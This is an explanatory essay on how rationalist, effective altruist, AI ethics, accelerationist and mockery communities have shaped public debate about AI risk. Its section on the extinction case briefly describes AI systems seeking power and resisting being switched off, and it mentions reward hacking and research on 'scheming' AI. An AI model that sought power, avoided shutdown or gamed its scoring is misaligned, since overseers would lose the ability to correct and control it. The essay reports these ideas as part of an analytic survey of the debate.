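# How rival online communities have shaped public debate about AI risk

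## The communities and the ideas needed to study them

The debate about AI risk is a public argument over what harm artificial intelligence may do, how soon, and who ought to prevent it. Part of it concerns existential risk, or x-risk, the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Another part concerns present harms, which AI already causes or people accuse it of causing, such as biased decisions, surveillance, misinformation and job loss. Companies, universities and governments now take part, but many of the arguments they use took shape earlier in a few online communities whose members read one another closely and, fairly often, with contempt.

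### Five groups

In *Rat Traps*, a critical essay, the once-regular reader Han traces the rationalists to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of reasoning. One of the blog's contributors, Eliezer Yudkowsky, split off the forum LessWrong in 2009, and within a few years its leading writers had their own blogs. The best known is Scott Alexander's, first called Slate Star Codex and, since 2021, Astral Codex Ten. Nobody knows how many rationalists there are. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) had answers from 5,975 readers, while LessWrong's unofficial census attracted only 279 people in 2024. In *the general social survey and the acx survey*, the census organiser accepts either readership as a reasonable approximation of the community.

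Effective altruism (EA) began with a focus on charity. Philosophers and students in Oxford, including Toby Ord and William MacAskill, wanted to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given sum of money or a career. They settled on the name in 2011. Some of them came to see AI catastrophe as one of the most pressing problems, and the movement's donors became major funders of AI safety work. Members meet on the EA Forum, in university groups and at conferences, and many arrive through 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser. In 2024, 2,078 people answered the movement's own survey. Engagement fell in the two years after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by EA's most famous donor. It grew by 20 to 25% in 2025, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is growing again*.

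The AI ethics critics are researchers and writers who are most concerned with present harms and corporate power, and who reject the extinction framing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace the wider field of AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape science. The field came together as a community in the 2010s. Its main academic venue is FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that first met in 2018, and its members also argue on social media and in the press. There is no membership list from which to count them. Two of the critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of artificial general intelligence.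 Many people who work on AI ethics would not endorse that argument.

Accelerationists want AI built faster and regard safety regulation as the greater danger. Their movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, appeared in 2022 among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter (now X), and its name is a pun on effective altruism. Several prominent technology investors later adopted the label. The movement is still found mainly on X, but it also has newsletters and occasional parties. Adding "e/acc" to a username takes a few seconds, so counting usernames would be a poor way to estimate how many people hold the view.

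The mockery forums exist to make fun of the rationalists. Users of a Reddit forum about bad philosophy founded SneerClub in 2015 because so many of their posts were about this one group. Since 2023, members have also gathered on awful.systems, a small independent site. In April 2026 the forum's front page there showed 1,247 readers, and much of the page was the work of a contributor called CinnasVerses. An entry titled *Sneer Club* on the wiki of LessWrong, a rationalist site, treats the name as a general term for groups of bullies who are "powerfully reinforced by getting in what feels like good hits" on a chosen victim in friendly company.

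These groups overlap, some of them heavily. In LessWrong's 2024 census, 26% of respondents counted themselves effective altruists and another 31% answered "sorta". But the share of EA survey respondents who first heard of the movement through LessWrong fell from 39% in 2014 to single digits ten years later. Both surveys are voluntary, so the trend is more reliable than any one percentage. SneerClub's moderators call their targets "the TREACLES", an anagram of TESCREAL, which suggests that they at least read some of the same work as the ethics critics. Han reports that some critics think rationalist blogs lead unwary readers into e/acc, although the leading rationalists and the accelerationists want opposite things from governments.

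| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong. |
| 2011 | The Oxford group adopts the name "effective altruism". |
| 2015 | Reddit users found SneerClub. |
| December 2020 | Gebru leaves Google after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. |
| 2022 | Pseudonymous Twitter users launch e/acc. |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause. |
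| May 2023 | Researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement that sets extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. |
| February 2025 | The British government renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. |
| September 2026 | The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about extinction. |

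### Subcultures, and adversaries by circumstance

Han calls the rationalists a subculture, and the term suits most of the five communities. A subculture is a group inside a larger society with its own vocabulary, ways of earning standing and places to meet. Rationalists say they "update" on evidence when they change their minds, and many open a post with its "epistemic status", a line about how sure the author is. SneerClub's regulars know this vocabulary well enough to parody it. Han, a birdwatcher, compares rationalists to birders because members show off how long they can focus on a subject that matters to the group and bores everyone else, and says the community rewards both real and performed oddity. "Subculture" fits the ethics critics least well, since many of them hold university posts and earn their standing much as other academics do, by publishing.

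"Adversarial" describes how two groups relate on a particular question, not a trait of either group. Rationalists and ethics critics are opponents on whether extinction deserves a hearing, but they often agree, against the accelerationists, that governments should regulate AI companies. Bristow and colleagues list much common ground between people who worry about extinction and people who work on present harms. Both generally think that technology companies fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and both support many of the same policy proposals. Members also direct hostility at their own communities. Han praises rationalists as "masochists who love self-criticism".

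### More than two sides

Accounts of the debate often reduce it to a contest between two camps, one worried about the future and the other about the present. The pause letter of March 2023 helped establish that view. Its sponsors asked laboratories to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and more than 30,000 people signed. Another group of researchers, who also studied AI's dangers to society and wanted AI companies restrained, publicly objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and left out harms the industry was already causing.

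Bristow and colleagues call the resulting picture a false binary because people's opinions do not fall into two fixed sets. In the stereotype, an "Alignment" camp cares about extinction, treats the problem as technical and thinks the excitement about AI is justified, while an "Ethics" camp cares about social harm, treats the problem as social and thinks the excitement is unjustified. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, whether companies profit from talk of extinction, and how much control anyone has over the pace of development. A person's answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to their answers to the others. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, thinks AI is enormously powerful but fears about it are baseless, so he fits neither camp.

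The two-camp picture leaves out many people. Bristow and colleagues mention security specialists, open-source developers, regulators, libertarians and people in the poorer countries where most of humanity lives. They also mention d/acc, a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, to speed up defensive technologies in particular. Both the political left and the right include people who fear uncontrollable AI and people who doubt the danger. Most people who worry about AI, or who think the worry overblown, belong to none of the five communities and have probably never heard of LessWrong. Although surveys miss many members and signing a letter takes little effort, the pause letter alone drew about five times as many signatures as the largest of the communities' surveys drew responses.

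This objection is limited because Bristow and colleagues worked from published arguments, which can show that mixed positions exist but not how common they are. If nine in ten people did hold one of two sets of views, the binary would be a crude but useful summary. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on the evaluation of AI systems, Johnson (2026) keeps the labels "AI-Ethics" and "AI-Safety" for convenience but concedes that the borders are fluid, since some people count alignment research, the attempt to fit AI to human values, as a third camp, and others place it in either of the two. The group names are safest when applied to a venue or to people who use them for themselves, and they mislead when applied to anyone who voices an opinion typical of a group.

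The two-sided picture may also help create the division it describes. Political scientists speak of ideological sorting when opinions on separate questions cluster into rival packages. Bristow and colleagues warn that the more sorted a debate becomes, the fewer "surprising validators" remain, people who publicly say the other side has a point. Without them, each group knows the other mainly through its loudest members. This prediction comes from research on other conflicts, and Bristow and colleagues did not test it on AI.

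### Frame, boundary work, in-group norm, gatekeeper

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard definition of a frame in 1993. He wrote that framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an interpretation of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A single sentence can promote all four, as in the headline of a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today."

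The title presents the problem as a conversation about the wrong subject. It attributes this problem to the people talking, with the unstated premise that attention given to the future is taken from the present. The moral judgement comes mostly from the word "doomsday", which brings to mind sects and street preachers. The remedy is to stop the conversation, and the title opens with it as an order.

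Three months later Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two AI researchers, published an article in *Time* whose headline used nearly the same elements. They accepted that AI could bring doomsday but argued that this was no reason to keep quiet about the harm it does now. The two headlines do not contradict each other on any fact about present-day AI. They differ over the premise about attention, which *Nature*'s editors assumed and Brauner and Chan rejected. Researchers can test that premise empirically. Frames often work this way, by including a contestable claim in a sentence that is mainly about something else. Entman added that many sentences perform only one of the framing functions, or none. For example, a report that says only that a letter's signatories want a six-month pause gives a remedy and leaves readers to infer the problem.

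Boundary work is the effort to mark who counts as a legitimate expert. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in 1983 with the case of John Tyndall, a physicist and popular lecturer in Victorian Britain. Gieryn argued that Tyndall drew the boundary of science differently depending on the rival. Tyndall praised science as practical and grounded in observation when he wanted to set it apart from religion, but as theoretical and pure when he wanted to set it apart from the work of engineers and mechanics.

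Much of the boundary work in the AI debate concerns single words. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving "safety" for the prevention of extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it misidentifies. Reserving "ethics" for work on harms such as bias is also misleading, since effective altruism is itself a position in moral philosophy. Cruder ways of dismissing opponents before examining their arguments are also common. Ethics critics have called extinction fears pseudo-religious, and people on the other side have dismissed work on bias as a set of political "pet issues".

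An in-group norm is a community's shared rule about how to argue, what to say in public and whom to trust. Few communities write their norms down, and outsiders usually learn them by breaking them, but SneerClub's moderators have posted theirs beside the forum: "This is sneer club, not debate club." A patient, ten-paragraph rebuttal that opens with an estimate of the author's confidence would earn respect on LessWrong but be mocked on SneerClub. This is one reason to be careful about inferring what people think from their tone, since a writer may be scornful or polite mainly because the venue rewards it. A norm can also outlast the belief behind it when each member privately doubts the group's line but keeps quiet, supposing that nobody else doubts it. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

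A gatekeeper is a person or institution that decides which claims reach a wider audience. In the classic study, from 1950, David Manning White asked an editor at a small American newspaper, whom he called Mr. Gates, to keep every wire-service story he rejected during one week and write his reason on each. Mr. Gates used about a tenth of what he received. He often cited lack of space, but some of his notes showed that he disliked a story or simply didn't believe it.

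The gatekeepers for claims about AI include editors and reporters, reviewers who choose conference papers, and aides who decide whom a legislator will meet. Most of them belong to none of the five communities and have little time to learn about their disputes. Mr. Gates could choose only among stories already on the wire, and a legislator's aide likewise chooses among experts whose names are already in circulation.

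## The rationalist and effective altruist case: extinction as a neglected problem

Rationalists and effective altruists make much the same case about AI, and one of its clearest versions for newcomers is careers advice. Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) wrote *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* for readers of 80,000 Hours who are choosing a career. The organisation has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Fenwick and Qureshi are "not certain" that AI could cause human extinction, but they think the risk deserves very serious attention and defend that view with five claims.

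People will probably build advanced AI systems that pursue long-term goals. Such systems may be inclined to seek power and take it from humanity, and they could succeed. People might create them without enough safeguards, even knowing the risks. Few people work on the problem, and more effort would help.

The second claim is the least intuitive, because the argument doesn't assume that anyone programs a machine to seek power. A system can usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, if it has more money and computers and nobody can switch it off. Systems with very different goals would therefore have reason to pursue the same means, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the standard illustration in a 2003 paper. A machine told to make paperclips, and clever enough to overcome resistance, uses up everything within reach to make more of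 them. That includes people, even though the machine has no hostility towards them.

The first four claims are predictions about AI and the people who build it, while the fifth is about where one more person's effort would do the most good. Someone could fully accept the danger and still choose to work on malaria if enough people were already working on AI risk, or if their own work on it would make no difference.

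### Why a modest probability is enough

Effective altruists compare problems by expected value, which multiplies the size of a benefit by the chance of getting it. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction this century and a research programme could lower that to 4.99%. With about eight billion people alive, the programme would save 800,000 lives in expectation, more than malaria kills in a year. The argument doesn't depend on counting future people, but longtermists would include everyone who might live later, which makes the total vastly larger.

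In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) cite a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. The survey asked about the long-run effects of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Only about a fifth of the researchers invited took part, and being good at building AI doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting its effects.

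Critch and Krueger also estimate the risk of human extinction from nature alone. They use Laplace's law of succession, a simple rule for events that have not yet happened, which puts the chance of an event on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n trials without it. Humans have survived the last 100 centuries, so the chance of extinction in the next one is 1/102, or about 1%. They call this calculation naive and treat the result as an upper limit. They use it to argue that if extinction does come this century, humans will almost certainly have caused it.

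Jason Matheny, whom rationalists and effective altruists quote at length, suggested in 2007 that so few people work on a danger of this size because policymakers rarely plan far beyond the current administration, and because anyone who pays to reduce the risk gets no noticeable private return. The headcounts fit his explanation, at least for the early years. *Building the field of AI safety*, an appeal for recruiters, puts the number of people working full time on the risks of advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile* reports an estimate that about a thousand times as much money went into making AI more capable as into making it safe.

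Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who has studied the community, argued in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the problem is no longer neglected because so much money now goes into it. She and the recruiters can both be right, since a field can grow thirtyfold and still be tiny compared with the AI industry. But the case for joining depends on how much the next recruit would add, which probably falls as more people join.

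The weakest number in the arithmetic is the improvement from 5% to 4.99%. Nobody has measured how much any research programme changes the probability of extinction, and a reader who thinks the effect is a thousand times smaller would calculate 800 lives saved instead of 800,000. Another worry is that, with enough at stake, expected-value reasoning will justify acting on almost any far-fetched story. Yudkowsky himself named this problem Pascal's mugging. Most people who fear extinction from AI answer that they are not relying on tiny probabilities, so the dispute is again about whether 5% is reasonable.

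### How the community argues, and how it sounds elsewhere

LessWrong's moderators read every newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and an established member's vote counts for more than a beginner's. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of 884 posts about AI risk, these rules reward humility, charity towards opponents and reasoning in probabilities. These norms work well among people who share them.

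Rationalists put numbers on their beliefs so that others can see exactly where they disagree and check later who was right. "Ten per cent" commits a speaker to more than "a real possibility" does. Outside the online forums, the habit is best known through p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) mentions that Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at one of his AI forums asking guests for theirs. Such a figure is easy to repeat without the reasoning behind it, and listeners may mistake it for a measurement. Some effective altruists make the same complaint about their own side, saying that putting a guess into a simple model makes it look like research.

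Members are also supposed to answer the strongest version of an opposing view, which they call steelmanning. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* accordingly has a section on the arguments against working on the problem. This earns trust on LessWrong, but in a television debate each concession helps an opponent who makes none. The practice also makes posts longer, and some of the posts in the LessWrong study ran to more than twenty pages.

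Extinction by machine was a strange idea in the 2000s, and the subject might not have survived without a tolerance for such ideas. But LessWrong also gave room to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a 2025 essay in the AI publication Transformer, mentions posts on "techno-eugenics" and the claim that AIs might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. David Krueger, the co-author of the 2020 report and now a professor in Montreal, warned the forum's readers about the effect of such claims. He wrote that some established researchers conclude that people on LessWrong are at the peak of "mount stupid", the stage at which beginners are most confident despite knowing very little. Those researchers then have a reason to ignore the extinction argument without reading it.

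The private vocabulary creates a similar problem. One post quoted in *From Paperclips to Bombs* asks readers to sample a random plan from "the space of all writable plans", weighted by length. According to the post, if that plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious feat, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. The wording is useful to regulars because it locates the danger in the plan, regardless of the character of the machine that carries it out, but most other people would need it explained. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on extinction risk, wants the public to hear about AI from people they know. In *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 essay in Transformer, he contrasts such people with "strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language".

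Rationalists also worry about information hazards, meaning true information that does harm when it spreads. Many thought that publicity about very powerful AI would start a race to build it, so they preferred to work quietly with researchers, executives and officials. Transformer concedes that this fear was not paranoid, because Bostrom's 2014 book about the danger partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But quiet influence looks suspicious to outsiders. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that they cannot easily tell how far to trust people's stated motives when their actions lead to the same outcomes as "deliberate power-seeking".

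The community was also uneasy about reporters. A 2020 dispute with the *New York Times* over the identity of Slate Star Codex's author deepened its distrust. But when a community avoids reporters, they learn about it from other people, including those who dislike it. Critch and Krueger wrote the same year that press coverage relied heavily on science fiction and that this put some academics off the subject. They listed science-fiction associations and secrecy among several things that could prevent a society from discussing extinction sensibly. They also feared that false alarms would discredit later warnings, and that opinion would divide along party lines, as it has on climate change.

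### Four ways of spreading an idea

Ahmed studied the community from outside with Klaudia Jaźwińska and three other colleagues, all listed as members by Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of the online journal First Monday. They began in 2022 by looking at who was receiving grants from the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the result as an ethnography, a study based on close observation of a group's practices. Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They identified four activities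 that sustain the community and spread its ideas.

One is online community-building, through forums and careers advice. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom, finds the forums and takes a job at an AI company. The funder's survey in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* suggests that this path is common. In 2023, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that the funder supported among the four main influences on their careers. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). Funders have an interest in finding that their grants work, but respondents listed these influences without prompting.

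Forecasting turns speculation about the future into dates and percentages that journalists and officials can use. Ahmed said on Overthink that the community's polling organisations similarly supply figures on how many people fear that AI will kill everyone. The community's research papers spread quickly because many go straight onto a forum, where others build on them without waiting for peer review. Ahmed attributes this speed to the urgency of the subject.

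Prize competitions draw in people who might otherwise not have taken part. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for an argument that would greatly change its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive or how likely it was to end in catastrophe. The fund was willing to pay more than most institutions would to be proved wrong, but to win, a sceptic had to accept its questions and answer them in probabilities.

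Ahmed also told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection to EA. She added that some computer scientists took Future Fund money as they would any other grant, without asking what the donor hoped to achieve. But most of the people she interviewed struck her as "very earnest", and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists.

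The study is more convincing on how the community works than on how much these activities explain. It deliberately did not examine parallel communities, so it cannot show that AI safety relies on jargon, prizes or friendly networks more than other young fields do. It also could not separate the effect of community-building from that of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released during the research. The special issue was somewhat insular too. Its co-editor Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that many of the papers had struggled to get published elsewhere and that the contributors reviewed one another's work.

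### From a bestseller to a single sentence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument from online forums to the *New York Times* bestseller list. Bostrom was a professor at Oxford, and computer scientists soon took up the concern too. In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded a centre at Berkeley to study how to keep AI compatible with human interests. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the same year, turned the philosophers' concern into a technical agenda of five problems, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). One was reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in how its designers score it.

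Engineers could work on reward hacking without believing that AI would kill anyone, and their papers mostly dealt with smaller harms. As late as 2020, Critch and Krueger knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk explicitly and at length. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes AI safety as a young field with regular workshops at the big AI conferences but no conference of its own.

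Two months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, started commissioning an issue on AI. Its editors expected their biggest task to be convincing anyone outside "a small community of professional worriers". By the time they wrote their introduction, the public conversation had changed a great deal.

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter came out in March 2023, about a week after GPT-4. Its signatories included Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks. The letter was not only about extinction. They asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation, but also whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take over all the jobs. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter didn't go far enough. He wrote in *Time* that he expected everyone on Earth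 to die if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions. Sherman, the television producer, came to the subject through that article.

In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In Entman's terms, the statement names a problem and contains a moral judgement on its importance. It gives no cause, remedy, probability or date, so people who disagreed about all of those could sign it.

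Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers outside the rationalist forums, and their support made it much harder for an editor or an official to dismiss extinction as a worry of people who had never built AI. Scientists still disagreed, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, rejects the argument. Politicians nevertheless paid attention. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, finds signs of the community's influence in a Senate roadmap that focused mostly on innovation but included a section on guarding against AI risks. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical paper, finds the same thinking in the frameworks AI companies publish to set out which dangers would make them act.

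Much of the original argument did not reach this larger audience. The public heard that experts feared extinction and thought it as serious as nuclear war, but heard far less about expected value, the interests of people not yet born, or why a machine with a harmless goal might seek power. The proposed remedy also changed. 80,000 Hours had asked its readers to consider a new career, advice of little use to most newspaper readers, while the pause letter called on laboratories and governments to act.

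Some of this trimming was deliberate. Critch and Krueger focused on human extinction because it is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad. They left out futures in which humanity survives but never flourishes, which Bostrom also counts as existential risks. Ahmed, drawing on the researcher Mollie Gleiberman, told Overthink that effective altruism has a palatable public face and a more contestable core, which includes the fear of AI and some transhumanist beliefs. If this is a charge of concealment, it is hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours, which has openly put AI first since 2016. The charge is fairer when applied to people who play down their EA connections.

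At the same time, discussion on LessWrong was shifting toward more tangible threats. *From Paperclips to Bombs* used a program to sort posts into those about abstract future threats and those about tangible ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. In the year after ChatGPT's release, the tangible share rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because the program agreed with human readers on 85% of a test set of only 40 posts, and many posts mixed the two kinds of threat. Most people who posted wrote about both, which counts against the idea that the forum had split into factions.

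### The charge of insularity

Transformer argues that safety researchers have built a "parallel universe for knowledge creation", with their own training programmes, funders and places to publish. Researchers must win the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write that sort of paper, and were too busy.

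This kind of isolation can damage the research. Academics complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, keep rediscovering existing methods. Other critics compare studies of "scheming" AI with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what their animals did. They suspect that people who expect AI to go rogue will over-interpret odd behaviour in the same way.

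Sympathetic sources also make these criticisms. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), 17 experts discussed the AI safety field's mistakes, and excessive insularity was among their main complaints. One of them, Daniel Filan, drew a comparison with oil, saying that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

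The usual reply is that universities had declined to take up the subject. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment and the people worried about extinction as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Government funders had little interest in the work. Speed also mattered. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

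This reply is persuasive as history but weaker as a defence of present habits. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a leading training programme, have risen about twentyfold in three years. The reasons Krueger collected were mostly about convenience, and none was rejection by academics. Long comment threads on LessWrong provide scrutiny, often faster than a journal would, but mainly from readers who share the author's assumptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers keep their close community but document and share their work so that outsiders can challenge it.

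Transformer's other essay is about the public, whom the movement long excluded by design. In it, Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will shape the result. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a broad movement about jobs, children and data centres would end up dropping extinction, and could waste the credibility of experts, which he considers one of the cause's best assets. Both could cite a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI, McCoy to argue that the cause needs allies and Leicht to argue that those allies would easily abandon it. Some of the movement's founders have nevertheless begun to look for a larger audience. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices in Berkeley.

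## The AI ethics critics' case: present harms and the ideology behind AGI

The AI ethics critics start with people whom AI systems have already harmed. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to footage of a theft. The detectives admitted their mistake only when he held a printed still from the footage next to his face. Three years later Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, was arrested after another false match and began having contractions in custody. Both are Black, like most people known to have been wrongly arrested because of such matches.

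Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work on Google's ethics team, wrote *The AI Con* (2025). They tell these stories right after describing the forum where Senator Schumer asked his guests for their p(doom). They think Schumer asked the wrong question, because something like doom had already arrived for some Detroit residents.

The critics treat AI as a product that companies choose to build and that police forces, employers and hospitals choose to buy. The people it harms usually had no say in either decision. The critics want builders and buyers to be held accountable for the results, and they want the people most affected to be consulted before a system is built.

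The critics therefore also pay attention to grammar. In the KQED podcast episode *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender objected to sentences like "AI needs lots and lots of data." The people who want to build a system need the data, and they collect it. When a sentence leaves them out, a regulator can't tell from it whom to question.

It also omits the workers who clean the data. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* cites a *Time* report that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. Companies now collect so much data that they may not know what it contains. LAION-5B, a set of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it.

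Bender calls "doomerism" another kind of hype, because saying that a company's product might kill everyone implies that the company has built something very powerful. The critics add that such talk distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. The warnings may flatter AI companies, but that doesn't settle whether they are true.

Critics also object to the idea that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is inevitable. AGI usually means a system that can match people at most or all mental tasks. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses two essays that present it as the next age of human history. Critics argue that describing AGI this way hides the fact that particular firms and investors chose to pursue it and could have chosen otherwise.

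The evidence for present harms is strongest where researchers have measured them. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. According to Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, the error rate for dark-skinned women reached 35%, while the programs made almost no mistakes with white men. Individual arrests prove that a harm exists but are weak evidence of how common it is, and no number of them can rule out a larger danger in the future.

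### Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's ethical AI team and writing a paper with Bender and others, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It was about large language models, which already supported Google's search engine and which ChatGPT later made famous. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four risks discussed in the draft. Training the models took a lot of electricity. Their training text was too large for anyone to document, so nobody could check it properly for racism and other abuse. Work on the models drew research away from systems that might understand language or need less data. And because the output reads as if a person meant it, the models could easily fool people.

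In late November a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru sent a six-page response to the objections and asked for a discussion. Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had complied. Gebru then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone managers had consulted, and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused. On 2 December, while she was on holiday, Google cut off her email and said it accepted her resignation, but she says Google fired her.

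Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks. He also said the paper ignored newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. The draft had 128 references, however, and Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had only checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures, never for the quality of the literature review. Gebru said she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she wrote it.

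Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned, but agree that managers stopped an ethics team's paper on a technology central to the business. The managers' motive is less clear. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she didn't know what had set off the dispute and doubted it was only the paper. She had fought with the company for two years over its treatment of women and Black employees, and had just sent colleagues an email telling them to stop writing diversity documents because nothing changed.

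Within two weeks, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition calling the affair "unprecedented research censorship". Many critics decided against working for change inside the industry. But Gebru still saw a place for ethics researchers in companies, provided that the law protected whistleblowers and that outsiders had real oversight. Without those protections, she feared that researchers would do what her co-lead called "fig leaf" work. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna is now director of research. In 2023, Gebru still said that companies would not regulate themselves "unless there is external pressure" (Fortune, 2023).

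Effective altruists drew nearly the opposite lesson in those years and sent people to work in the labs and influence them from within. Someone who had watched Google push out its best-known ethicist would wonder what a company's safety researchers were free to say.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru then turned from how companies build AI to why they want AGI. She wrote a paper with Torres, who had been a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. They kept having to explain each person's ties to various movements. As they recalled in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Nick Bostrom alone was a transhumanist, a veteran of the Extropian movement, a founder of longtermism and a close colleague of the leading modern Cosmist. They coined TESCREAL to avoid repeating such lists. According to Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest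 AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the investor Marc Andreessen had put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile by June 2023, a year before First Monday published the paper.

| Ideology | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond human biology. | Julian Huxley popularises the word in 1957. |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, lifespan and growth can expand without limit. | Max More and Tom Morrow found the Extropy Institute in 1988. |
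| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon overtake humanity and transform history. | An Extropian coins the word "singularitarian" in 1991. |
| Cosmism | Our successors should settle space and re-engineer the universe. | Ben Goertzel publishes a manifesto in 2010. |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better. | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong in 2009. |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. | The Oxford group adopts the name in 2011. |
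| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority. | Effective altruists coin the word in 2017. |

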